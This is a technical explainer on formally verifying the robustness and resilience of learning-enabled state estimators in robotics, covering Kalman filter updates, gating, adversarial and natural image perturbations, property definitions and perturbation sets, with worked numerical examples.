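# Formal verification of robustness in learning-enabled state estimation for robotics

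## State estimation with neural networks, and what verification adds

State estimation means working out where a robot is, how fast it is moving and which way it points from noisy, incomplete sensor data. The same methods can estimate the state of an object the robot watches, such as a car ahead. A learning-enabled state estimator uses a neural network for part of this work, usually to process camera images. Tiny changes to a neural network's input can make its output badly wrong, so engineers want to know how large an error this can cause in the state estimate. Formal verification tries to answer this question with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated set. If the estimator fails on some input in the set, a verifier may find that input instead.

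For example, the navigation filter of PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, estimates the drone's orientation, velocity, position and gyroscope bias from sensor measurements. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) place this kind of filtering in the middle of a loop they call see-think-act, in which sensors produce local observations, the estimator merges them over time, and planning and control act on the result. An estimation error can therefore cause the robot to move incorrectly.

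### From image to estimate

State estimators mostly use neural networks to process camera images. A perception network turns each image into detections, which are candidate positions of the tracked object. The original version of YOLO, a family of fast object detectors, divides the image into a 7-by-7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, or 98 per image, each with a position, a size and a confidence. Software discards low-confidence and duplicate boxes, and an association step picks the remaining detection that most plausibly belongs to the tracked object. A Kalman filter then combines this detection, called the observation, with a prediction based on earlier frames.

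Some designs also put a network inside the filter. KalmanNet, which *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based State Estimation* (2024) examines, builds a recurrent network (one that carries memory from step to step) into the Kalman equations so the filter can learn complex motion and noise from data. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) applies the idea to driving data and counts how often the normalised errors fall inside a 90% acceptance region, the range they should occupy nine times in ten if the filter's stated uncertainty is right. This is a sensible check of calibration, but it only measures frequency, so a filter can pass even if one error in ten is almost arbitrarily large.

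In *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) keep a conventional Kalman filter downstream of the perception network. This makes the analysis easier because the filter is a few lines of known algebra and only the network is opaque.

### The Kalman update

The filter carries two things from one time step to the next: the state estimate $s$, a vector that might hold position and velocity, and the covariance $P$, a matrix that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. At step $k$ it first predicts, using a motion model:

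$$\hat{s}_k = F s_{k-1}, \qquad \hat{P}_k = F P_{k-1} F^{T} + Q$$

The hats mark predicted values. $F$ is the transition matrix. For a car at near-constant velocity, it adds the displacement over one frame to the position. $Q$ is the covariance of the process noise, which accounts for motion that the model misses. The superscript $T$ means transpose.

When an observation $z_k$ arrives, the filter compares it with what it expected and computes a weight for the difference:

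$$y_k = z_k - H\hat{s}_k, \qquad S_k = H\hat{P}_k H^{T} + R, \qquad K_k = \hat{P}_k H^{T} S_k^{-1}$$

The measurement matrix $H$ picks out the part of the state that the sensor can see, typically position. The difference $y_k$ is the innovation, $S_k$ is its covariance, $R$ is the covariance of the measurement noise, and $K_k$ is the Kalman gain. The correction then reads

$$s_k = \hat{s}_k + K_k y_k, \qquad P_k = (I - K_k H)\hat{P}_k$$

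where $I$ is the identity matrix.

The update is easy to compute by hand when each matrix is a single number. Suppose the filter predicts that a car is at pixel 100 along one image axis, with variance 25, and that the measurement variance is also 25. The filter observes position directly, so $H = 1$. The innovation variance is $25 + 25 = 50$ and the gain is $25/50 = 0.5$. A detection at 110 gives an innovation of 10, and the estimate moves half of that distance, to 105. Its variance drops to 12.5.

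The gain sets how much the filter relies on the detection. With a measurement variance of 75, the gain would be 0.25, and the same detection would move the estimate only to 102.5. As the measurement variance approaches zero, the updated estimate approaches 110. Welch and Bishop (1995), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, derive the gain as the value that minimises the error covariance after the correction, assuming that the noise is Gaussian and independent from one step to the next. An attacker who chooses the errors breaks that assumption, as does a shadow that causes detection errors in the same direction for ten frames.

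Before correcting, most trackers apply a gate, which rejects any detection too far from the prediction. This distance is usually the Mahalanobis distance, $D = \sqrt{y^{T} S^{-1} y}$, which measures the innovation in standard deviations. In the example, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$ px. A gate of 2 accepts the detection at 110, since $10/7.07 = 1.41$, and rejects one at 120, since $20/7.07 = 2.83$. Autopilots do much the same with ordinary sensors. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* documentation describes a logged test ratio for each sensor, and the filter rejects the measurement when this ratio is above 1.

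The gate also limits how far one accepted detection can move the estimate. The largest innovation it accepts here is $2 \times 7.07 = 14.14$ px, and a gain of 0.5 halves that, so a wrong detection can shift the estimate at most 7.07 px from its prediction in one step. Errors inside the gate can still accumulate over several steps, because each accepted detection moves the next prediction and the gate moves with it.

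The covariance also doesn't show when a detection is wrong. In the formulas above, $P_k$ depends on $F$, $H$, $Q$ and $R$, but not on the value of $z_k$. Detecting the wrong car at 110 reduces the variance to 12.5, just as detecting the right car would. Welch and Bishop note that when $Q$ and $R$ are constant, the gain and covariance soon settle at fixed values that an engineer can compute before the robot runs.

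Monitoring the innovations provides a better alarm, but it is less reliable than it looks because most diagnostics use only the innovations that passed the gate. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that gating and picking the nearest detection change the statistics of the accepted innovations even when all the Kalman filter's assumptions hold. A monitor that compares these innovations with the textbook distribution is therefore using the wrong reference.

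### When an error in one frame reaches the track

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, usually too small for a person to notice, that someone chooses to make the network err. Under the standard definition, $x_2$ is an adversarial example for a correctly labelled image $x_1$ if the network labels $x_2$ differently and $\|x_1 - x_2\|_p \le \epsilon$. The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change (for $p = 2$, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences), and $\epsilon$ is the limit on it. Natural perturbations occur without an attacker. In aerial video, for instance, false alarms arise from changing light, poor alignment of successive frames, and parallax, which makes tall buildings and trees appear to move.

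Either kind can corrupt a detection while barely changing the track. The gate may reject the false detection, or the gain may reduce its effect, and later correct detections bring the estimate back toward the true state. Association can also correct errors. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) handles a detector that sometimes reports a car as facing backwards. When the detected and predicted headings differ by between 90 and 270 degrees, the tracker turns the predicted heading by 180 degrees before computing the Mahalanobis distance.

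*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) measured this tolerance. Attacks that targeted only the object detector had to succeed over 98% of the time to affect the tracks, which no attack technique could do at the time. The paper also presented an attack that took the tracker into account, and it could move a car's tracked position into or out of an autonomous vehicle's path by corrupting as little as one frame. The 98% figure therefore applies only to attacks that ignore the tracker and should not be read as a safety margin.

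Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020) examined the interaction more closely in *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, using a system that follows cars in wide-area aerial video with convolutional networks and a Kalman filter. They made the networks miss the tracked vehicle using DeepConcolic, a tool that generates test images to exercise a network's internal features systematically. The misses lasted one to four successive frames, starting between the 5th and 20th frame of tracks up to 30 frames long. They then compared each attacked track with the original.

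Some attacked tracks drifted away, while others converged back to the original, which means the system had recovered from the network's error. The effect depended on timing. On one track, an attack on frames 5 and 6 caused more deviation than an attack on frames 11 and 12. More surprisingly, in another comparison, disturbing frames 9 and 10 pushed the track further off than disturbing frames 9, 10 and 11. Sun and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty from the components other than the networks. The result means that counting the frames in which the network failed is not a valid way to rank attacks on the system. The paper supports these findings with pictures of individual tracks but gives no failure rates, so it does not show how often such behaviour occurs.

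They also found the tracker more sensitive to consecutive missed detections, which the gate may explain. The worked example uses this tracker's measurement variance and gate. When no detection passes the gate, the filter skips the correction and its uncertainty grows. Suppose each new prediction adds 25 to the variance and the predicted position stays at pixel 100. After two missed frames, the predicted variance is 75, the innovation variance is 100 and the standard deviation is 10 px. A neighbouring car at pixel 120, which the filter would have rejected at first, is now 2 standard deviations away, on the edge of the gate, and the filter accepts it. The gain has risen to 0.75, so the estimate jumps to 115, and the filter may then follow the wrong car.

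The time lost to two missed frames depends on the robot. The aerial video runs at 1.25 frames per second, so the filter goes 1.6 seconds without a correction. Gammelli and colleagues report about 30 frames per second for the object detector on a quadrotor, so two frames take about 67 milliseconds, during which the drone hardly moves.

### Testing, attack search and proof

Testing runs the system on selected inputs and checks the outputs. Coverage criteria measure how thorough a set of tests is. Neuron coverage, for example, requires that each neuron's activation exceed a threshold in at least one test. Even full coverage leaves most possible images untested, and Sun and colleagues state that testing a network raises confidence but doesn't provide a guarantee.

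Attack search uses an algorithm to look for a counterexample, a specific input on which the property fails. DeepFool, one of the algorithms that Huang and colleagues use, moves an image step by step towards the nearest boundary at which the network changes its answer. Finding a counterexample proves that the property does not hold. If the search finds none, the property may still be false, because the algorithm may have missed a counterexample.

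Formal verification analyses all possible behaviours of a model of the system at once. In the running example, let the property be that a perturbation moves the corrected estimate by at most 3 px from its undisturbed value of 105. Testers might try a thousand disturbed images and find every detection between 107 and 113, but this would not guarantee anything about the next image. A verifier might instead prove that no image in the perturbation set can put the detection outside the interval from 106 to 114. All detections in this interval pass the gate, and the gain halves the spread, so the estimate must lie between 103 and 107. The deviation is then at most 2 px, and the property holds for every image in the perturbation set, including those that nobody has generated.

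Verifiers usually cannot compute the exact range of a large network's output quickly, so they compute an enclosure that contains it. Say the true range is still 106 to 114 but the enclosure runs from 102 to 118. A detection at 118 would fail the gate and leave the estimate at 100, which is 5 px off, so the verifier cannot certify the property. It has no counterexample either, because no image in the set produces a detection at 118. The result is therefore "unknown", and the remedy is a tighter enclosure or more computing time.

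A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always determines whether the property holds, given enough time. The enclosure method above is sound but incomplete. Verifiers usually achieve completeness by splitting the problem into smaller cases until each can be analyzed exactly or decided easily. The developers of PyRAT, a French verification tool, describe it as sound in general, including for the rounding errors of computer arithmetic, and as complete for networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Even a complete tool returns "unknown" if it reaches its time limit.

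The yearly competition for neural network verifiers penalises wrong answers much more heavily than it rewards correct ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running it through the network. Proofs are harder to check, so anyone who relies on a "holds" verdict is trusting the verifier's code.

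In practice, verification tools combine these methods. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, first simulates a fixed number of inputs to look for a counterexample, then tries a coarse enclosure, then finer ones, and uses exact analysis where feasible. For larger networks it also offers conformal prediction, a statistical method whose guarantees are only probabilistic. A buyer told that a network "has been verified with NNV" therefore needs to know which method produced the result.

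A competition instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Verifying a state estimator takes more steps, most of which depend on the result of an earlier one. The engineer first states the property: which quantity must stay within what tolerance, and whether a temporary excursion is acceptable if the estimate recovers. The engineer then chooses a perturbation set, and a network verifier bounds the detections that any image in that set can produce. If the robot needs a full pose (position and orientation), a geometric calculation turns bounds on image features into a region that must contain the true pose. The engineer follows the error through the filter's predictions and corrections and, where association might switch from one detection to another, searches the tracks that could result. When the robot acts on the estimate, the analysis must also include the controller, because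 its commands affect the camera's later images. If any stage produces a counterexample, the engineer redesigns the estimator or adds a run-time monitor. If the proof succeeds, the engineer must still compare the model used in the proof with the robot that will operate.

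## Stating the property: robustness, resilience and their thresholds

A verifier can only check a property that is definitely true or false. "The tracker copes with bad images" is too vague because it doesn't specify how damaged the images can be, how much error is acceptable or how soon the tracker must recover. Huang and colleagues (preprint; journal version in *Neurocomputing*, 2024) replace it with two properties. Robustness concerns how much an attacker must change the images before the track goes wrong, and resilience concerns how far the track can stray and still come back.

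### Two optimisation problems

Both definitions compare an attacked track with the original track of the same vehicle. Write $s_k$ for the original estimate at step $k$ and $\tilde{s}_k$ for the attacked one. The deviation at that step is

$$d_k = \|s_k - \tilde{s}_k\|_2$$

The track runs from step 0 to step $e$, and the attacker can change the images between steps $l$ and $u$. The attack cost $c_k$ is the size of the image changes the attacker needs at step $k$. The tracker picks the detection nearest to its prediction, so an attacker who wants it to pick the third-nearest must hide both nearer ones. If hiding them at step $k$ takes changes of size 3 and 4, then $c_k = 7$.

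The robustness problem is

$$\min_{\text{attacked tracks}} \; \sum_{k=l+1}^{u} c_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k=0}^{e} d_k > \epsilon_{\text{rob}}$$

Its solution is the cheapest attack that pushes the accumulated deviation above the tolerance $\epsilon_{\text{rob}}$. The resilience problem is

$$\min_{\text{attacked tracks}} \; \max_{l \le t \le u} d_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_e > \epsilon_{\text{res}}$$

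Here the search covers the tracks that are still off by more than $\epsilon_{\text{res}}$ at the last step and finds the one that strayed least. Any attacked track that strays less than this ends within $\epsilon_{\text{res}}$. In both problems a larger minimum is better, and the minimum is infinite if no attacked track exceeds the tolerance.

The property holds if the minimum is greater than a required threshold $\theta$. For robustness, $\theta$ is an attack cost, and the property means that every attack with cost at most $\theta$ keeps the accumulated deviation within tolerance. For resilience, $\theta$ is a distance, and the property means that the estimate recovers from every excursion of at most $\theta$. Each check covers one original track in one scene, so a claim about the tracker in general needs many checks or a different argument.

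The definition of robustness sums the cost over the attacked steps, but Huang and colleagues' algorithm for computing it divides that sum by the length of the attack, $u - l$. A total cost of 12 with $u - l = 3$ then becomes 4. Anyone who sets $\theta$ or compares two published values has to know whether the sum is divided by $u - l$.

### Two five-step tracks

Suppose an attacker who changes the images at steps 1 and 2 can produce only two attacked tracks from an original track. The accumulated tolerance is 20 px and the final tolerance is 2 px.

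| | Deviation at steps 0 to 4 (px) | Sum | Largest | Final | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track A | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Track B | 0, 12, 9, 3, 1 | 25 | 12 | 1 | 7 |

Track A is robust because its deviation adds up to only 14 px, but it is not resilient because the deviation is still growing at the end. Track B jumps 12 px away and exceeds the accumulated tolerance, so it is not robust, but it is resilient because it returns to within 1 px. Huang and colleagues show a real track of each kind from their aerial video. They explain the difference with a limit on the deviation at each step, although their formula uses the sum. In this example, a per-step limit of 6 px gives the same results as the limit on the sum.

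Only track B breaks the accumulated tolerance, so the robustness value is its cost, 7. If the engineer requires $\theta = 5$, the robustness property holds. Only track A fails to return, so the resilience value is its largest deviation, 5 px. The resilience property holds for a required threshold of 4 px and fails for 6 px, with track A as the counterexample. Track B strayed more than twice as far but recovered. A tracker can therefore have a low resilience value because of a slow drift that isn't obvious in any single frame, even though it recovers from much larger jumps.

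As written, the formula takes the largest deviation between steps $l$ and $u$, while the attack lasts. On track A that is 3 px, so the resilience value is 3, not 5, and a threshold of 4 px fails. The 5 px deviation comes from the end of the track. Huang and colleagues report largest deviations that occur at the end of a track, well after the attack, so their results appear to use the whole track. This is more natural, but it makes some thresholds meaningless. A track that ends more than $\epsilon_{\text{res}}$ away has a largest deviation above $\epsilon_{\text{res}}$, so any $\theta$ up to $\epsilon_{\text{res}}$ holds for every tracker, however bad.

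The resilience value also does not measure the attacker's effort. A tracker might recover from any excursion below 50 px and still be easy to push 60 px away with invisible noise. To account for both, an engineer can set a limit on the attacker's effort and require recovery from every attack within it. With a limit of 5 in the example, the attacker can produce track A, which does not recover, so the tracker fails the requirement.

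### Networks that answer in one step

Huang and colleagues argue that robustness and resilience coincide for a feedforward network, which computes its output from one input and keeps no memory. Their example is DAVE-2, an NVIDIA network that drives a car directly from camera images. If such a network is the whole system, there is only one step, so the accumulated, largest and final deviations all equal $d_1$. The network has no later step in which to recover, so an output that is too far off is both a robustness failure and a resilience failure.

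This follows from the definitions if the two tolerances are equal. Huang and colleagues also set the attack cost equal to the deviation, which would make the two minimum values identical. They give no proof, and the equality does not hold in general, because the cost measures a change in the image and the deviation measures a change in the output. If a network multiplies its input by 10, a change of 0.1 moves the output by 1. With one step and a tolerance of 1, the resilience value is just the smallest deviation above 1, which gives no information about the network. The robustness value still gives the input change that an attacker needs, about 0.1. Specifying robustness is therefore enough for a single-shot network.

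For future work, Huang and colleagues also suggest separating robustness from resilience again by treating the layers of the network as successive steps. Robustness would then mean that the computation as a whole does not diverge, and resilience would mean that the values inside a given layer do not diverge. Recurrent networks have real time steps, so the original distinction applies to them.

### The same words in other fields

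Software engineers use "robustness" differently. Huang and colleagues report that the joint ISO, IEC and IEEE vocabulary for software engineering uses the term for a system's ability to function correctly when given invalid inputs, such as a truncated image file. An adversarial image is a valid input, with the right dimensions and legal pixel values. A tracker can reject every malformed file and still follow the wrong car when pixel values change by a few grey levels, so a certificate of robustness in the software sense doesn't cover the attacks in this section.

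That vocabulary does not include resilience. Huang and colleagues take the software meaning from Murray, Mejias and Keiller, who call software resilient if it withstands the failure of a critical component and recovers in good time. In a state estimator, the failure might be a broken camera, a dead unit in the network or a wrong entry in one of the filter's matrices. The resilience formula covers none of these because it considers only disturbed images. *RobResilience* (2026) is closer to the software meaning. It builds on Giaretta's framework for robots whose devices an attacker has compromised. That framework checks during operation whether the disruption and the loss of performance are tolerable, and whether a countermeasure is feasible.

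Control theorists sometimes swap the names. Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, define resilience as the largest disturbance under which a system still meets its specification:

$$g_\psi(x) = \sup\{\varepsilon \ge 0 : \text{every run from } x \text{ with disturbances up to } \varepsilon \text{ satisfies } \psi\}$$

Here $\psi$ is the specification and $x$ is the starting state. If even the undisturbed run violates $\psi$, the value is 0. Saoud and colleagues note that this value is also the smallest disturbance that can break the specification, so it is very close to what Huang and colleagues call robustness. Saoud and colleagues reserve "robustness" for how much one could widen the system's runs without breaking the specification, a measure that ignores how disturbances build up over time.

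A small example shows how much robustness and resilience can differ. Suppose a filter halves its deviation at each step, a disturbance then adds up to $\varepsilon$ px, and the specification allows a deviation of up to 7 px over three steps. Starting from zero, a disturbance of 4 px per step gives deviations of 4, 6 and 7 px, which reaches the limit without exceeding it. Resilience, as Saoud and colleagues define it, is therefore 4 px. Robustness by their definition is 7 px, because the undisturbed deviation is zero and could be widened by 7 px without violating the specification. A buyer who took 7 px as the tolerable disturbance per step would overestimate it by 75%.

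Another tradition separates robustness from resilience by how the system responds to a disturbance. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) treats robustness as one of four dimensions of resilience, alongside adaptability, survivability and recoverability. A robust system withstands a disturbance without changing its decisions or configuration, whereas an adaptable one changes them. For example, a wireless network can survive the loss of a base station through redundant links or by rerouting traffic, but only rerouting counts as adaptation. Whether a Kalman filter is robust or adaptable in this sense is debatable. It runs the same equations throughout but widens its gate when detections go missing, which Huang and colleagues count as adaptation.

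*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes both kinds of mismatch in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error. Some policies recover from bad starting states but fail under continuous noise, while others tolerate the noise but cannot recover from an unusual start. This suggests a simple test for an estimator. An engineer can start the filter from a wrong position or velocity, give it clean images and check whether its estimate returns to the vehicle's true position and velocity. Because the test requires no attack on the network, it measures the filter's ability to recover separately from an attacker's ability to disturb it.

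### Recovery by a deadline

The resilience formula checks the deviation once, at the last step of the recording, so the time a tracker has to recover depends on when the attack ends. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, tracks last up to 20 steps and attacks end between step 5 and step 16. That leaves 3 to 14 further steps, or 2.4 to 11.2 seconds of video. A tracker can therefore fail on a late attack just because the recording ends before it has time to recover.

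Time-bounded resilience fixes this by specifying a number of disruptions $n$, a period $a$ in which they can strike, and a recovery time $b$. *Technical Report: Time-Bounded Resilience* (Ban Kirigin, Comer and colleagues, 2024) defines it for systems that plan their actions. The model has goal states, critical states that the system must never enter, and a list of possible disruptions.

- A run is $(0,a,b)$-resilient if it reaches a goal state within $a+b$ time units and never enters a critical state.
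- For $n > 0$, a run is $(n,a,b)$-resilient if it is $(0,a,b)$-resilient and, for every disruption that can strike it after an elapsed time $d \le a$, some new run from the disrupted state is $(n-1,\,a-d,\,b)$-resilient.
- A system is $(n,a,b)$-resilient if it has at least one such run.

Take $n = 2$, $a = 4$ and $b = 6$. If the first disruption occurs at time 3, one more can follow during the remaining time unit. The new run has $1 + 6 = 7$ time units to reach a goal, so the disruption uses up time without extending the overall deadline of time 10.

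The new run after each disruption is a change of plan, which Ban Kirigin and colleagues regard as the difference between resilience and robustness. Replanning also makes the check rapidly harder as the number of disruptions $n$ grows, because the verifier has to show that there is a plan such that, for every disruption, there is another plan, and so on for $n$ rounds. In their test case, a traveller has to reach two events despite delayed, cancelled or diverted flights. If the traveller leaves on the last workable day, no plan is resilient to even one arbitrary disruption. Leaving a day earlier allows for any two disruptions, but not any three. The program took about 0.15 seconds to confirm resilience to two disruptions and 7.5 seconds to rule out resilience to three.

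A Kalman filter with a fixed rule for choosing detections has no plans to choose from, because the detections determine a single track. For such a tracker, the definition simplifies to the requirement that, after any $n$ corrupted detections in the first $a$ steps, the estimate must come within tolerance by step $a + b$ without entering a critical state on the way. The critical state could be a deviation so large that the tracker has lost the vehicle. Ban Kirigin and colleagues cite the preprint by Huang and colleagues as one of several application-specific formalisations. Their own definition is more general, but the engineer must specify what counts as a goal, a critical state and a disruption.

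Reaching the goal once may not be enough, since an estimate that swings back and forth can pass through the tolerance by chance. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, add a period for which the recovery must last. They use signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating when a measured quantity must stay within limits. For a requirement $\varphi$, such as "the deviation is at most 2 px", their formula is

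$$R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi) = \neg\varphi \; \mathbf{U}_{[0,\alpha]} \; \mathbf{G}_{[0,\beta)}\, \varphi$$

The symbol $\neg$ means "not", $\mathbf{U}$ means "until" and $\mathbf{G}$ means "always". $\varphi$ may stay false for up to $\alpha$ steps from the start of a violation, and once it becomes true again it must stay true for $\beta$ steps. Chen and colleagues explain that simpler formulas don't work because "always within tolerance" forbids even a brief excursion, while "eventually within tolerance" permits a recovery that lasts only one step.

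A closer alternative is "within $\alpha$ steps, a period of $\beta$ good steps begins", which engineers often call stability. Suppose the deviations from the start of the violation are 9, 1, 8, 1 and 1 px, with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 2$. The stability formula accepts this track because of its last two steps. The final-step test of Huang and colleagues, with a tolerance of 2 px, also accepts it. Chen and colleagues reject it because the first recovery lasts only one step. They also score recovery time and duration separately. The estimate recovered after one step, two steps before the deadline, but held for one step fewer than required, so the score is $(2, -1)$. A designer can see from this score that the filter recovers fast enough but doesn't stay recovered for long enough.

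A deadline also limits how much a verifier has to check. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that it is enough to examine the $\alpha + \beta$ steps after a disturbance to check a related pair of recovery and durability requirements. For the tracker in this example, that would be 5 steps, or 4 seconds of aerial video.

### Choosing what to require

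In their main example, Huang and colleagues set the accumulated tolerance to 120 over 20 time steps and the final tolerance to 1. They describe both values as empirical and suggest choosing them from reference data, according to what users need. They acknowledge that the verification result depends on the tolerances, the norm and the attack algorithm that computes the cost. The five-step tracks show how much the result can change with the accumulated tolerance alone, even though the tracker stays the same. With a tolerance of 20 px, the robustness value is 7. Lowering the tolerance to 10 px makes track A a violation too, so the value drops to 4 and the tracker fails the required threshold of 5. Raising it to 30 px removes both violations, and the value becomes infinite.

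It is better to derive the tolerance from whatever uses the estimate. If neighbouring cars are at least 20 px apart and the estimate stays within 10 px of the correct car, no other car can be closer to the estimate. A planner's safety margin around each vehicle also gives a limit. Where no such limit exists, the engineer can report the minimum for a range of tolerances, so that readers can see whether the verdict depends on a favourable choice.

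An accumulated tolerance also suits most safety requirements poorly. A total of 120 px over 20 steps allows an average of 6 px per step, but it also allows a single jump of 115 px. The vehicles in this video are less than 10 px long, so the estimate could jump more than eleven vehicle lengths in one frame and still pass. The result also depends on track length, since a constant deviation of 7 px passes over 10 steps and fails over 20. A per-step bound, $d_k \le \epsilon$ for every $k$, avoids both problems. If brief excursions are acceptable, the engineer can combine a wide per-step bound with a deadline for returning within a narrower one.

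These formulas measure deviation as a distance between whole state vectors, which contain both position and velocity, so the norm mixes pixels with pixels per frame. Separate limits for position and velocity are easier to justify, and a counterexample then shows which limit was exceeded.

A harder problem is that deviation measures distance from the undisturbed estimate, and that estimate may be wrong. Suppose the tracker has already switched to a car 30 px from its target before any attack. An attack that leaves it there causes no deviation and counts as harmless, while one that happens to push it back to the right car causes a deviation of 30 px and counts as a failure. If the undisturbed estimate is known to be accurate, the triangle inequality gives a limit on the true error:

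$$\|\tilde{s}_k - s_k^{\text{true}}\| \le \|s_k - s_k^{\text{true}}\| + d_k$$

An original error of at most 3 px and a deviation of at most 6 px give an estimation error of at most 9 px. The 6 px bound might come from a proof, but the 3 px bound usually comes from measurement, so the 9 px bound is only as reliable as the test data. When true positions are available, the engineer can bound the estimation error directly. The aerial dataset allows this because people annotated every vehicle and its trajectory by hand.

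Measuring against the original track also penalises acceptable recoveries. The original estimate might sit near the front of a car and the attacked one settle near its middle, 4 px away. Both follow the right car, but the attacked track fails if the final tolerance is 1 px. Huang and colleagues say that recovery could instead mean returning to some other acceptable path. To specify this, the engineer defines a set $A_k$ of acceptable states at each step, such as all positions within the outline of the right car, and requires the estimate to be in $A_k$ by the deadline. For a robot that estimates its own position, the set might contain every estimate accurate enough for the planner to avoid obstacles. The set must not be so broad that it includes positions on the car in the next lane.

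A requirement for the aerial tracker could then be that, for every disturbance in an agreed set that affects at most three successive frames, the estimated position stays within 10 px of the true one at every step. The estimate must also be within 3 px no later than four frames after the last disturbed frame, and stay there for five frames. Each limit has a unit and a reason, and a single track that violates the requirement would refute it. The engineer still has to decide which disturbances belong in the set.

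## Choosing which perturbations to cover

A proof gives no guarantee for images outside the perturbation set, so it is irrelevant if the set leaves out the disturbances the robot meets. If the set includes images that the camera could never produce, the network may fail on one of them, and then no proof exists.

### Changes to pixel values

The most familiar set is a norm ball around one image $x_0$:

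$$\mathcal{X} = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

For $p = \infty$ the norm is the largest change in any pixel, so every pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$, independently of the others. This is a reasonable model of sensor noise and includes slight changes in overall brightness, but it is a bad model of movement. Suppose a black region (value 0) meets a white one (value 1), and the camera turns just enough to shift the edge by one pixel. The pixels along the edge change by 1, so the ball contains the shifted image only if $\epsilon = 1$, and that ball contains every possible image, including pictures of other scenes.

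A value of $\epsilon$ also means little without the norm and the number of pixels. In *GUARDIAN*, a run-time safety filter, Rober, Rose and How (2026) let each pixel of an 8-by-16 runway image change by up to 0.021. Changing every pixel by that much gives a Euclidean change of $0.021 \times \sqrt{128} \approx 0.24$. On a megapixel image, the same change per pixel gives $0.021 \times \sqrt{10^6} = 21$. A Euclidean limit of 0.24 on the megapixel image, spread evenly, would allow each pixel to change by only 0.00024, far less than one grey level. Engineers therefore can't compare Euclidean attack sizes between cameras with different resolutions.

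Benchmarks are a poor source of values for $\epsilon$. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses $\epsilon = 1/255$, a single grey level. Its proposers removed the images on which an attack succeeded or a simple verifier was sufficient. This selection makes the benchmark useful for comparing verifiers, but its $\epsilon$ is not tied to any hazard.

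Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verify networks that locate keypoints, which are landmarks on an object. They use the convex hull of a seed image $X_0$ and $n$ disturbed copies:

$$\mathcal{X} = \left\{\sum_{i=0}^{n} \omega_i X_i : \omega_i \ge 0,\; \sum_{i=0}^{n} \omega_i = 1\right\}$$

Every image in this hull is a weighted blend of the seed image and its perturbed copies. The hull works well for disturbances that vary in strength, because blending the seed image with a copy that has a dark shadow gives every lighter version of that shadow. Combinations are harder to cover because the weights add up to 1. If one copy has a shadow on an aircraft's nose and another has one on its tail, the hull contains both shadows at half strength but not both at full strength, so the engineer has to add a copy with both. Movement is again a problem. Blending a car at pixel 10 with the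 same car at pixel 14 gives two faint cars, so the hull contains that impossible image but not the real one with the car at pixel 12.

Event cameras report changes in brightness at each pixel, and software can turn their output into an image of zeros and ones. For such images, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, limit the number of flipped pixels to a budget $\tau$:

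$$\|I - \tilde{I}\|_1 \le \tau$$

These flips correspond to false or missing events. Even $\tau = 2$ on a 100-by-100 image allows about 50 million different images. The budget doesn't depend on where the flips occur, so ten scattered events count the same as ten in a line that looks like an edge of the target. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff also assume that noise never turns off pixels along the target's edges, because event cameras detect edges reliably. Dirt on the lens could break that assumption. Camera movement quickly uses up the budget, since shifting a 100-pixel edge by one pixel takes 100 flips.

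Some common disturbances need only a few parameters:

- Brightness and contrast: $x = a x_0 + b$, with $a$ and $b$ in fixed intervals. This changes the whole image in the same way, so it leaves out a shadow that falls across half of it.
- Blur: $x = k_s * x_0$, where $k_s$ is a blurring filter of width $s$ and $*$ means convolution. A single filter represents a lens out of focus but not one fast car against a sharp background.
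- Occlusion: $x = (1-m) \odot x_0 + m \odot c$, where $m$ is 1 on the covered pixels and 0 elsewhere, $c$ is whatever covers them, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

The difficult choice in modeling occlusion is which pixel values $c$ to allow in the occluding patch. If the engineer leaves $c$ free on a 10-by-10 patch, the set gains 100 independent pixel values, and most combinations look like static. Fixing $c$ to plain grey excludes the case where another car passes in front of the target, which is probably the worst case for a tracker.

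### Camera motions and sets of poses

For a moving camera, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, define the set through the motion itself. In simplified notation,

$$\Omega_B(x_0) = \{G^{x_0}(\kappa) : \kappa \in B\}$$

Here $\kappa$ lists the motion parameters, $B$ gives an interval for each, and $G^{x_0}(\kappa)$ is the image after the motion. A change in camera pose has at most three translations and three rotations, so this set of images has at most six dimensions, while a norm ball has one per pixel.

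Shifting the camera sideways by $t$ metres moves the image of a point at depth $Z$ by $ft/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f = 500$, a 10 cm shift moves a point 2 m away by 25 px and one 500 m away by 0.1 px. Turning the camera sideways by 1° moves a point at the image centre by about 8.7 px at any distance. Covering a set of translations therefore requires some knowledge of depth, which isn't needed for a set of pure rotations.

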